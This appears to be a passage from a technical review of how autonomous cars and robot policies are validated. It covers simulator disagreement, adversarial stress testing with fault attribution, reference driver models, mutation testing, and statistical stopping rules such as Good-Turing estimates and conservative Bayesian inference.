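The study offers a way to choose which passing runs to check on a track. The researchers ran each network several times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much its steering varied. Large variation means the network is uncertain.

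| Uncertainty in simulation | Passing combinations | Failed with the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 42 | 21 |
| At or below the median | 44 | 4 |

Testing only the uncertain half would have found 21 of the 25 hidden failures. Selecting tests by the simulated car's position on the road didn't work, so selecting them by uncertainty needs confirming on other tracks and systems.

### When simulators disagree

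Comparing one simulator with another is cheaper than testing on a track. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios, each in both a simple simulator and a detailed one. The simple simulators use less physics to model the car's motion, and one of them gives the driving software exact obstacle information instead of lidar data. The tests covered two driving systems and three situations: a pedestrian crossing the road, a car cutting in, and a lane change on a highway.

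The two simulators gave the same result in 62% of the scenarios for one driving system and 79% for the other. These rates would probably be higher in ordinary traffic, because many of the scenarios came from a search for failures. Nearly all of the matching results were passes. Only 1.7% of the scenarios ended in failure in both simulators, which is less than a tenth of those that ended in failure in at least one.

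The search wastes time if the simple simulator reports failures that don't happen in the detailed one, and it moves away from real weaknesses if the simple simulator passes runs that would fail in the detailed one. SimFusion tries to avoid both problems.

1. It runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators.
2. It trains a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings whether the simulators will agree.
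3. During a genetic search, it sends a new scenario to the simple simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, and otherwise to the detailed one.

The table gives the average number of failures per search, counting only those the detailed simulator confirmed. Each method had the same amount of time. The third method skips some simulations by using a model trained to predict their results.

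| Search method | Pedestrian crossing | Car cutting in | Highway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Detailed simulator with predicted results | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

The simple simulator ran the most tests, or close to it, in every situation except the cut-in, yet led to the fewest confirmed failures. Its speed was of little use, probably because the search followed the wrong signal.

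Most of SimFusion's lead seems to come from mixing fast and slow simulations, though Sorokin and colleagues credit its learned choice of simulator. In their control experiment on the highway, SimFusion found 22% more failures than a version that chose the simulator at random. The random version must have found about 36 failures, so it still found more than twice as many as the search that used only the detailed simulator.

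SimFusion also misses failures, which creates false confidence. In a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% of the pedestrian tests and 16% of the highway tests failed when rerun in the detailed one. The study did not include a physical car, so even its "confirmed" failures may be false alarms.

Other researchers have combined several simulators to filter out failures that appear in only one of them. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that simulators whose results match each other may still not match physical results. For example, if two simulators both leave out lens glare, both could show the car detecting a pedestrian in time when glare would prevent a real car from doing so. When simulators disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the scenario is a good candidate for a track test.

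### What 235 studies measured

The track and small-car experiments are unusual in reporting whether real tests passed or failed. Lambertenghi and colleagues screened 4,195 publications and found 235 studies, published since 2018, that measure the reality gap in driving tests or try to reduce it. They grouped the main measurements into four types.

| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
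| Sensor data or perception, such as how well a detector works on simulated images | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as the car's speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration or steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions or near misses | 34 |

Only 61 studies used at least two of these families. Nine used at least three, and three used all four.

A difference between simulation and reality affects a test result only through a chain of causes. In the dusk turn, unrealistic light changes the result only if it delays the software's detection of the pedestrian, the delay changes the braking, and the change in braking moves the robustness value across zero. A study that measures only image quality can't show whether all of these steps occur. Even a study that measures several steps has to show that each difference causes the next.

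Of the 235 studies, 179 try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. Their methods include better sensor models, simulated traffic that copies recorded drivers, and tests that combine simulated and real equipment. Some of these combined tests put a real car in simulated traffic, as Feng and colleagues did in 2023. This removes errors in modelling the brakes and tyres, but a simulated driver may still behave unrealistically. Evidence that a method narrows the gap doesn't show that the remaining gap is small enough for a given purpose.

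Lambertenghi and colleagues count 132 studies that compare simulated results directly with matching real ones, but the real results may come from a recording, which allows only an open-loop test. In 55 studies, the real-world reference used real surroundings, sensing and vehicle control, and 50 of those included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware. Outsiders can check few of the results, because 188 studies released no code, data or other material.

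The review covers only peer-reviewed work in English and leaves out industrial reports. Developers of commercial systems may have compared far more simulated and real runs than any university, but private comparisons can't reassure the public. The reviewers call for shared collections of paired simulated and physical tests that report all four combinations of pass and fail and separate routine cases from borderline ones. Developers could then estimate the rates of false alarms and false confidence separately for each kind of situation.

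### Simulators learned from recordings

Some developers now train a neural network to act as the simulator. Waymo did this for driving with its World Model (2026). In robotics, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's Veo video model to evaluate the company's robot policies.

A learned simulator of this kind typically takes recent camera images and the robot's next movement, and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images with another movement, and the cycle repeats, making the test closed-loop. The developer doesn't have to write equations for how a cloth folds. But the model may let a gripper lift a cup that would have slipped in reality, which creates false confidence in the policy. Small errors can also build up, because each generated image becomes part of the input for the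 next.

There is some evidence that learned image models preserve the details a test needs. Stocco and colleagues used such a model to make simulated images look real, then trained a network on those images to estimate a real car's position on the track from its camera. On 6,638 real images, the estimates were wrong by 2.3 centimetres on average, or about 4% of the track's width, so the altered images must have kept the shape of the road largely intact. This check did not cover whether a model can keep the physics right through a long sequence of movements, which is harder.

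How well a learned simulator agrees with reality also depends on how testers measure agreement. Suppose a developer tests three versions of a robot policy and gets these hypothetical success rates.

| Version | Success in the simulator | Success with the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% |

The correlation between the two columns is 1, and the simulator ranks the versions correctly, so a developer who only wants to pick the best version can rely on it. But version A fails three times as often in reality as in the simulator, which would badly mislead a developer who needs to know how often the robot drops a cup. The success rates in *LIBERO-Plus* and other robot benchmarks that run in conventional simulators may also differ from the rates in reality.

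A simulation can match a robot's real success rate without correctly predicting which runs will fail. Suppose a robot fails in 20 of 100 simulated runs and in 20 of the 100 matching real runs. If the failures are all in different runs, the simulation predicted 20 failures that didn't happen and missed 20 that did. An engineer who wants to fix specific failures therefore needs to compare the results run by run.

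## When a provoked failure counts against the system

An adversarial agent with enough freedom can hit any car, so a collision may reveal nothing about how well the car drives. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) applied adaptive stress testing (AST) to a simulated crossing with two cars and two pedestrians. A pedestrian caused each of the 25 failures the search returned, typically by running towards a car that had already stopped.

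Defenders of tests with reckless simulated road users argue that real road users can be reckless too. *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, 2024) cites studies in which the manoeuvres of other vehicles caused more than 80% of the accidents involving automated driving systems in California. The severity of a collision also matters even when the car is not at fault, because hitting a pedestrian at 2 metres per second usually does less harm than hitting one at 5.

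### Possible, probable and avoidable

Much of this dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether a real road user could behave this way, how probable that behavior is, and whether anyone could have avoided the result.

Whether the other road user's behaviour is possible, whether it is likely, and whether the system could have avoided the collision are separate questions. If a simulated pedestrian instantly speeds up from 1 to 10 metres per second, the behaviour is impossible and the test is at fault. A child could well run out between parked cars, but sometimes no driver could stop in time. Drivers rarely brake hard on an empty highway for no reason, but a car that keeps its distance can avoid the crash when one does.

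An *avoidable failure* is one that a competent driver or a feasible controller would have prevented in the same situation. Adaptive stress testing (AST) accounts for how likely a failure is but doesn't check whether it was avoidable.

### Two step-out times at dusk

With the car speed, walking speed and van position of Run B in the dusk turn, the pedestrian's path crosses the road 24 metres after the stop line, and the van hides the pedestrian for the first 1.25 seconds of walking. If the pedestrian steps off the kerb $D$ seconds after the car crosses the stop line, the car's remaining distance when the pedestrian comes into view is

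$$24 - 5\,(D + 1.25) \text{ metres}.$$

Suppose a human driver needs one second to react and then brakes at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity (6.9 m/s²), the figure that Corso and colleagues use. The stopping distance is

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 5 \times 1 + \frac{5^2}{2 \times 6.9} \approx 6.8 \text{ metres}.$$

With the same braking, the software in Run B must have reacted in about 0.15 seconds, which gives a stopping distance of about 2.55 metres.

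| | Pedestrian steps out after 2.0 s | Pedestrian steps out after 3.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left when the pedestrian appears | 7.75 m | 2.75 m |
| Human driver, one-second reaction | Stops 0.9 m short | Reaches the pedestrian's path before braking |
| Software, 0.15-second reaction | Can stop 5.2 m short | Stops 0.2 m short |

If the software hit the pedestrian who stepped out after 2.0 seconds, the failure would clearly be avoidable. In Run B, shown in the other column, the car broke the rule of keeping 0.5 metres away. The human driver would have done much worse, but the same software kept to the rule when the sun was higher. A feasible controller could therefore have avoided the failure, although the human driver could not.

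The human driver can keep the required gap only if the pedestrian steps out within about 2.1 seconds. If the pedestrian steps out after about 3.1 seconds, even a car that reacted instantly could not keep the gap by braking. An adversary that can choose any delay up to 4 seconds will find those later times.

The result also depends on when the comparison starts. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a study of Waymo's cars in reconstructed fatal crashes, distinguishes avoiding a conflict from avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun. A driver who slowed to 4 metres per second because of the van would have 7 metres left when the pedestrian from Run B appeared, and would need 5.2 metres to stop. This driver could still hit a pedestrian who stepped out later, but fewer step-out times would lead to a collision.

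### Rules of responsibility in the reward

Corso and colleagues built a test of fault into AST. They used *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of driving rules under which no collisions would happen if everyone obeyed them. For two road users moving in the same direction, the rear one must keep a distance of at least

$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_1 t + \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2 + \frac{(v_1 + a t)^2}{2 b_{\min}} - \frac{v_2^2}{2 b_{\max}}\right),$$

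where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the speeds of the rear and front road users and $t$ is the response time. The rear one may accelerate by up to $a$ during the response and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front one can brake at up to $b_{\max}$. With a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, this is the stopping distance from the dusk turn.

A similar formula covers sideways distance. When both distances are too short, the rules prescribe a response, such as braking at a minimum rate. Corso and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set share of the run.

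The test involved a car approaching a single pedestrian, with 1,000 sequences drawn from the trained adversary. Under the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it passed. Under the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every recorded collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run.

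The first part of that result follows almost automatically from the new failure criterion. The example is also debatable. The adversary chose sensor noise that made the car fail to stop for a pedestrian directly ahead, and whether the car is to blame depends on whether real sensors make such errors and how well the software should tolerate them. For runs without a counted failure, the printed reward formula also subtracts more when the car behaves worse. This seems to be the opposite of what the researchers intended, so the formula may contain a sign error.

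The rules Corso and colleagues used judge only how the car responds to a danger that already exists. A car could pass the van too fast, brake as hard as required when the pedestrian appeared, and receive no blame. The researchers also warn that the rules' numerical settings affect which failures the search finds. They set the response time to zero, for example, because their simulated car had no built-in delay.

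In the crossing with two cars, rewarding AST for finding failures unlike the earlier ones also made the search more useful, without assigning blame. Of the 25 failures it then returned, pedestrians caused 15, the lead car caused 4 by getting too close to a pedestrian, and the second car caused 6 by following the lead car too closely.

### Adversaries that have to drive well

Doreste and colleagues tried to discourage absurd attacks by training the adversary to drive well. They simulated a two-lane highway with one adversarial car ahead of the car under test. The adversary started as a copy of the driving network under test. They rewarded it for good driving, measured by high speed and use of the right-hand lane, and for getting close to the car under test and causing a collision. A test ended if the car under test overtook the adversary, so the adversary could not ram it from behind.

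The car under test almost never crashed behind an ordinary simulated driver. With the trained adversaries, it crashed in 95% of tests on average, compared with 39% when the car ahead chose its moves at random. In one type of crash, both cars changed lanes at the same time and collided. In another, the adversary moved into the tested car's lane and left it too little time to slow down.

The reward didn't require the adversary to leave the car under test enough room to avoid a collision, so the 95% doesn't show how many collisions were avoidable. Retraining gave better evidence, because the car had no collisions after it was retrained against one of the adversaries, which was no longer learning. A feasible controller could therefore avoid collisions, at least against that adversary.

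The retrained car avoided collisions by slowing to its minimum speed of 20 metres per second, although it could drive at 30. Doreste and colleagues question how likely such adversaries are on real roads and whether avoiding them justifies the loss of speed. A developer who fixes every provoked failure may end up with a car that drives too cautiously around ordinary people.

They also report starting the cars only 0.5 to 2 metres apart. At 25 metres per second, a car covers 2 metres in less than a tenth of a second. A careful driver would not have followed that closely, so a reference driver placed in the same position would start with a mistake it would never have made.

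### Human driving data and safety regions

Testers can also base the adversary's choice of moves on how often human drivers make them in recorded data, as Feng and colleagues did for highway driving. This helps establish how probable a manoeuvre is, but even a common manoeuvre can leave the car under test no way to avoid a collision. In *AuthSim*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise such methods for concentrating on producing collisions and often neglecting who was responsible.

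AuthSim divides the road ahead of the car under test into regions. In the danger region, the car cannot avoid a vehicle that keeps its current speed, even by braking instantly. In the boundary region, the car can avoid the vehicle by reacting quickly and braking hard. In the safety region, gentler braking is enough. The adversary's reward depends on how long it stays in each region, how far it enters, and how probable its presence there is. This reward encourages the adversary to challenge the car from the boundary region.

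For two vehicles in the same lane, the formula for the danger distance simplifies to

$$d_{\text{danger}} = \frac{(v_e - v_n)^2}{2b},$$

where $v_e$ is the speed of the car under test, $v_n$ is the speed of the slower vehicle ahead, and $b$ is the hardest braking. If the car under test doesn't accelerate while reacting, a response time of $t$ adds $(v_e - v_n)\,t$ to give the outer limit of the boundary region.

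Suppose the car drives at 25 metres per second, a vehicle cuts in at 15 metres per second, the hardest braking is 7 m/s² and the response time is one second. The danger region then ends 7.1 metres ahead of the car, and the boundary region ends at 17.1 metres. If the vehicle cuts in 12 metres ahead, the car must react within about half a second to avoid a collision. AuthSim therefore counts a collision as "avoidable" if a controller that reacts fast enough could avoid it, even if a human driver who takes the full second could not.

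Compared with existing methods, AuthSim increased the average cut-in distance by 5.25% and the average time between collisions by 27.12%. Yang and colleagues describe its advantage in efficiency as marginal. A 5% increase would lengthen a cut-in distance of 12 metres to 12.6 metres, and an average doesn't show whether any particular collision was avoidable. The regions are also based on the assumption that the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, so an adversary that cuts in and then brakes could still leave the car unable to avoid a collision.

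### Tasks that no robot could complete

Changes to the surroundings can also make a task impossible. A robot arm can't pick up a cup if a bottle blocks every path to it. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) uses a tool called AIProbe to separate failures caused by the robot's mistakes from failures caused by impossible tasks.

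AIProbe generates varied surroundings and tasks, then gives each task to an independent planner. The planner can use the same actions as the robot but not the robot's model of the world. It searches in the simulator for a sequence of actions that finishes the task safely. When the robot fails a task, AIProbe attributes the failure to the robot if the planner found a solution, and to the surroundings if it did not.

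Mehta and colleagues report that the tool found more errors, and more varied ones, than existing methods in five test domains. When the planner solves a task, its solution is strong evidence that the task can be solved. Its failure is weaker evidence that a task is impossible, because it searches only to a limited depth and may miss a solution. A tester who deletes every task the planner couldn't solve may therefore delete some failures that were the robot's fault.

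AIProbe excludes adversarial attacks, and applying the same idea to them would also give the planner an unfair advantage. In the dusk turn, a planner that can rerun the simulation could record when the pedestrian steps out, then stop the car in a later run before the pedestrian comes into view. Nearly every collision is avoidable with that information. A fair comparison would give the planner only the information available to the car at each moment.

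### The careful and competent driver

In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft Global Technical Regulation that requires automated driving systems to be free from unreasonable safety risk. They must also perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, 2026; see also UN News, 2026).

That phrase doesn't give a reaction time. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard, allowing for national differences. Manufacturers could compare the system with a *reference driver*, a model of how such a person would respond, or use a behaviour-based approach. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) would add guidance on interpreting the rules and what evidence to provide.

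Waymo has used reference driver models for several years. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe tests in which another road user starts a conflict and Waymo compares its system's response with such a model's. The earlier model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. Waymo (2022) reported that NIEON avoided 62.5% of a set of reconstructed crashes and Waymo's system avoided 75%, so some of the crashes that NIEON could not avoid were avoidable.

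### How the Reference Driver decides

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents a more complete model from Waymo and Delft University of Technology. Waymo calls it the Reference Driver, or ReD. It is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that explains behaviour as a way of minimising surprise.

Every 0.2 seconds, the model estimates another vehicle's position and speed from how large the vehicle appears and how fast its image is growing. It misses changes that are too slow for a human to see. It then predicts 75 possible futures, at first giving more weight to those in which the other driver obeys the traffic rules. Once that driver breaks a rule, the model relaxes this weighting.

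The model next calculates a surprise value, $\epsilon_t$, which measures how much worse its current plan looks than the best possible outcome. It adds this to a running total:

$$E_t = E_{t-1} + \lambda\,\epsilon_t.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly surprise accumulates. When $E_t$ reaches 1, the model samples new plans for braking and steering over the next six seconds. It picks the best one it finds, weighing a possible collision against leaving the lane, losing speed, and braking or steering hard. It also considers the value of gaining information, though this made little difference in the tests.

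The model's reaction time results from this process instead of being set in advance. In one simulation, two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front brakes. The model takes 0.6 seconds to detect the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to trigger a new plan, and 0.2 to move the simulated driver's foot between pedals, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

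In the dusk turn, a reaction time of 1.4 seconds instead of one second would change the verdict, because the driver who stopped 0.9 metres short of the pedestrian would instead reach the pedestrian's path at about 3.8 metres per second. The 1.4 seconds is the model's time for one braking car, so it doesn't establish how quickly people react to pedestrians.

### How closely it matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three situations. In the first, the car ahead brakes, and in the second, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. They adjusted 13 parameters by hand to match human behaviour in these two. They then tested the model without further changes on the third, in which a car turns right at an intersection without giving way.

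The model matched the human drivers' main patterns well. Its median reaction times at the intersection were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. Like them, it avoided most collisions when the turning car had first stopped and often crashed when that car had not. This is useful evidence because the model had not been tuned on the intersection, although there were only 26 human responses for each version.

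A model that matches human drivers must also reproduce their crashes. When an oncoming car headed straight for the driver, the model crashed in 82.3% of runs, and most human participants crashed too. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans reduced its crash rate to 51.6%. At the intersection, a version that made a new plan at every step, instead of waiting for surprise to accumulate, never collided with the car that had not stopped.

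A fast controller could therefore have avoided some crashes that the human-like model could not. But faster reactions aren't always better. Schumann and colleagues point out that swerving early to avoid an oncoming car could cause a crash if that car returned to its own lane.

Which of these versions to use depends on what "competent and careful" means. The study shows that the model resembles the people in driving experiments, but does not show that those people were especially careful. It does leave out some obvious lapses, such as those of the roughly 10% of participants at the intersection who crashed without any noticeable reaction.

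The published model also can't yet be used to judge the dusk turn. It doesn't represent how people perceive a pedestrian stepping into the street or how dusk and glare affect them, and it needs further work to handle several hidden road users. Each comparison with human drivers involves only one other vehicle, which doesn't react to the driver.

### A developer's own yardstick

Waymo (2026) uses ReD to assess how well its own system avoids crashes. Four of the paper's seven authors worked for Waymo, the company paid for part of the Delft research, and, according to the paper, pending patent applications may cover some of the techniques. A developer in this position benefits from a slower reference driver, because more of its system's collisions then count as unavoidable.

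Schumann and colleagues found that even moderate changes to $\lambda$ could greatly alter the reaction times. Matching human data limits how far a developer can adjust $\lambda$, but the developer still chooses which data to match.

Waymo has released research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can check the published results and try other settings. Waymo also says it is working with regulators and standards bodies to agree on how to use such models. A regulator could further reduce the conflict of interest by having an independent group set the parameters before any developer runs its tests.

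### True failures that a filter removes

Any rule that removes unfair tests can also remove real but unusual failures. If a tester kept only the dusk turns that the one-second driver could handle, they would discard every run with a delay above 2.1 seconds, including Run B. They would lose the evidence that dusk delays the software's detection of a pedestrian by 0.1 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a 0.1-second delay would add 2 metres to the stopping distance.

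Filters based on human driving can also wrongly reject the behavior of road users that aren't human. They would probably reject a car that drives between cones into closed freeway lanes, as Waymo's cars did in May 2026.

Even unavoidable collisions can show differences in how the software performs. If the pedestrian steps out after 3.2 seconds, a car moving at 5 metres per second has 1.75 metres left but needs 1.8 metres to stop, even if it brakes instantly. At dusk, the software would hit the pedestrian at about 3.3 metres per second. With the sun higher, it would brake a tenth of a second sooner and hit the pedestrian at about 2.0 metres per second. A filter that keeps only avoidable failures would discard both runs, along with the evidence that the software brakes later at dusk.

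Testers can avoid this by labelling failures instead of deleting them. They can record separately whether the behaviour was possible, how probable it was, which reference driver could have avoided the collision, and how fast the car was moving at impact. Engineers can then fix the clearly avoidable failures first and return to the others if a new sensor or a road incident makes them seem less strange.

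## What a test campaign that finds no failure shows

If a car passes all 3,000 of a developer's simulated tests, what the developer can conclude depends on how they chose the tests.

### The same result from three designs

If the 3,000 runs are independent random draws from simulated traffic, the $3/n$ bound applies, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs in that traffic. The real failure rate may be higher, because a real car can fail in situations that the simulated car handles.

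Now suppose the runs come from a covering array for ten parameters with five values each. Covering every combination of values for any four parameters takes 1,245 tests, so 3,000 runs can include each combination at least twice. The developer knows that every such combination passed when it was tried, but not how often the car would fail in traffic, because the array gives rare and common conditions the same weight. Suppose 3 in 10 trips combine the most common values of all ten parameters, and the car fails in 1 in 100 of those trips, which means it fails in at least 3 in 1,000 trips overall. A random campaign of 3,000 runs would include about nine such failures, but the array might include that exact setting only once or twice, and the car would probably pass.

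In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out that even full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. To calculate an overall failure rate from a sweep, a tester would need the failure rate in each part of the operational design domain (ODD) and the share of traffic in that part.

If an adversarial search chose the runs, the developer knows only that this search found nothing in 3,000 attempts. The $3/n$ bound assumes independent runs from ordinary traffic, but a search picks each run based on earlier results. For example, 2,900 of the runs could be near-copies of one turn past a parked van. The search may also have followed a misleading signal, as probably happened when Sorokin and colleagues searched with only a simple simulator.

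If a search method is good at finding failures, finding none with it can still be far stronger evidence than finding none in a random sample. Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs three methods needed, on average, to make a simulated humanoid fall. The last column below assumes every run has the same chance of a fall.

| How the tester chose starting positions | Runs to the first fall (median of five humanoids) | Chance of 3,000 runs without a fall |
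|---|---|---|
| At random | 110,000 | 97% |
| Replaying those that caused falls in training | 10,000 | 74% |
| Using a learned failure predictor | 33 | Practically zero |

A tester would learn almost nothing from 3,000 random runs of such a humanoid without a failure, but 3,000 runs without a failure when using the failure predictor would be strong evidence that the humanoid had improved. The predictor might work less well on a different system, so the tester has to check the search as well as the software.

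### Planting faults to test the search

One check, called *mutation testing*, is to put known faults into the software and count how many the search finds. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes planting the faults in the messages between a driving system's modules, for example by deleting a detected obstacle for one second. Shin would use a hazard analysis to choose faults that resemble mistakes that could hurt someone.

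Suppose a planted fault hides the pedestrian in the dusk turn from the planner for one second after the pedestrian comes into view. In Run A, the car has 9 metres to go when the pedestrian appears. It covers 5 metres during that second, then brakes harder than it did without the fault and still stops about 2 metres short. In Shin's terms, this run "weakly kills" the fault, because the car's controls change but the safety result doesn't. A run with Run B's van and pedestrian, but with the sun at +3°, "strongly kills" it. The car has less than 3 metres to go and stops in time without the fault, but hits the pedestrian before braking with it. If a test set contains only runs like A, the faulty software passes, so a clean result from that set is weak evidence that the software is safe.

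Shin suggests treating a fault as harmless if it doesn't change the car's controls in any test. This could make a poor test set look good, because the tests may never reach the situation where the fault matters.

If a search finds all 20 planted faults, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the search would miss fewer than 14% of faults of that kind. The figure applies to real faults only if they are no harder to find. For ordinary software, researchers have confirmed that tests that catch simple planted faults also tend to catch complex real ones. Shin lists whether this holds for driving systems, where failures often come from several modules interacting, as an open question and reports no experiment.

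Some driving studies have done this check informally. For example, the search by Koren and colleagues exposed a weakness they had knowingly left in their simulated car. But finding one known fault is little evidence of how many others a search would miss.

### Comparing searches and plotting discoveries

Testers can also run several search methods on the same software, since the best method may depend on the kind of road, as it did in the tests by Chang and colleagues. If two methods both find no failures, that is better evidence than a clean result from either alone, though two searches guided by the same robustness value may miss the same failures.

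When a search does find failures, the tester can plot the number of distinct types against the number of runs. The curve may resemble those seen in research on *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites an experiment by Liyanage and colleagues in which the amount of code reached grew logarithmically over long campaigns.

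On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in runs adds the same number of new failure types. If a search has found 10 failure types after 100 runs, 15 after 1,000 and 20 after 10,000, the next five will take another 90,000 runs. The search is far from finished at 10,000 runs, even though the plot looks almost flat there.

### The Good-Turing estimate

The *Good-Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next run will show a new type. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, which connects it to their work on German naval codes. The formula is

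$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{n_1}{N},$$

where $n_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once and $N$ is the number of runs. If 10,000 random runs contain four failure types that appeared only once, the estimate is 4/10,000, or 1 in 2,500.

This works because the next run should be about as likely to show a new failure type as any one of the 10,000 runs was to show a type that the other 9,999 lack. Four runs did, so the estimated chance is about 4 in 10,000. Four is a small count, so the true chance could easily be half or twice as large.

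In a campaign without failures, no failure type has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. Fuzzing researchers avoid this problem by counting what happens in passing runs, such as which parts of the code each run reaches. A driving tester could count sequences of events, such as "a car cuts in, the ego vehicle brakes, both drive on". If a collision counts as an event, the first failing run must contain a new sequence, so the chance of a failure can't exceed the chance of a new sequence. If 30 sequences each appeared exactly once in 3,000 clean runs, dividing 30 by 3,000 gives an estimated upper limit of 1 in 100. For random runs, this limit is ten times as high as the $3/n$ bound, but it also shows how much variety the runs have yet to cover.

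A single run can also add many new items at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program whose 100th run enters an unexplored branch. The number of code sections seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 1,021/100 = 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one of these sections, which gives an estimate of 3/100 = 0.03.

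In tests on eight real programs, their method had about a fifth of the original's error. With the database SQLite, for example, the chance of reaching new code fell below 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. A tester would have stopped after 7.2 minutes using their method and after 356 minutes using the original.

### Why an adaptive search distorts the estimate

*STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as discovering unseen species, notes that most species-discovery methods assume that the chance of encountering each species stays about the same throughout the campaign. A search guided by earlier results deliberately changes those chances. *DriveFuzz* (2022), for example, varies the weather, other road users and slippery patches, scores how well the car drove, and uses the score to steer the next scenarios towards worse driving.

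When a search like this finds a new failure type, it runs similar scenarios and soon finds the same type again, so that type no longer counts as seen only once. If this happens to three of the four types in the example, the estimate falls from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 10,000, although the search has not explored any new situations.

The search may also be getting closer to a failure it hasn't found yet, which raises the chance of finding it in later runs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for random fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk of an adaptive campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough may have needed to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer.

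Estimators adapted to this problem are still inaccurate. Lee and Böhme compared three of them in 24-hour adaptive campaigns on the same eight programs. One typically gave estimates about 2,600 times too low, and they were at least 100 times too low for every program. Another's estimates were typically about 70 times too high, and those from Lee and Böhme's own estimator were typically about 33 times too high. An overestimate wastes computing time, but an underestimate could persuade a developer to release unsafe software.

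Even a perfect estimate of the chance that a search will discover something new applies only to that search. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains this limit for computer security, where the estimate covers only attackers whose tools and resources are no better than the tester's. For a car, the chance that ordinary traffic will reveal something new may be very different from the estimate.

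### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers usually know something about a car's safety before they test it, and they can use Bayesian inference to combine that knowledge with test results. They start with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and update it with the results. But if the test finds no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and it is hard to justify the probabilities assigned to every possible rate.

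*Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) requires only a partial description of the prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to self-driving cars. The tester states a confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering target $\varepsilon$, and also states the lowest failure probability that is technically possible. Many priors fit these statements, so the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim the tester wants to make, and reports that confidence.

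Suppose the claim is that the failure probability is at most $p$, a less demanding limit than $\varepsilon$. After $n$ runs without failure, the worst prior is one that places probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. Bayes' rule then gives a confidence of

$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

The table applies this to the 3,000 random runs that found no failures, with a target of 1 failure in 10,000 runs and a claim of at most 1 in 1,000.

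| Confidence before the test that the car meets the target | Confidence in the claim after 3,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.3% | 830 |
| 50% | 93.7% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 62.3% | 5,710 |

Strong prior evidence therefore reduces the testing required, and weak evidence increases it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for deaths on the road. If a developer is 90% confident before testing that its car meets a target of being 100 times safer than human drivers, CBI requires 69 million miles without a death to show that the car is as safe as they are. If the developer is only 10% confident, CBI requires 476 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million.

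The most disputable number is $\theta$. The figure of 69 million miles applies only if the developer is 90% sure, before testing on public roads, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on a simple safety subsystem that can bring the car to a stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They would also consider how often similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be safe in use. Simulated runs without failure can raise $\theta$ too, but the tester can't count the same runs again as test results. However many runs without failure follow, these prior assumptions can't support a claim stricter than $\varepsilon$.

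Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is conservative only about the uncertainties it models. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), any doubt about whether runs are independent eventually undermines confidence if failure-free runs keep accumulating. This is probably because a very long record without failures starts to suggest that the same easy test is being repeated.

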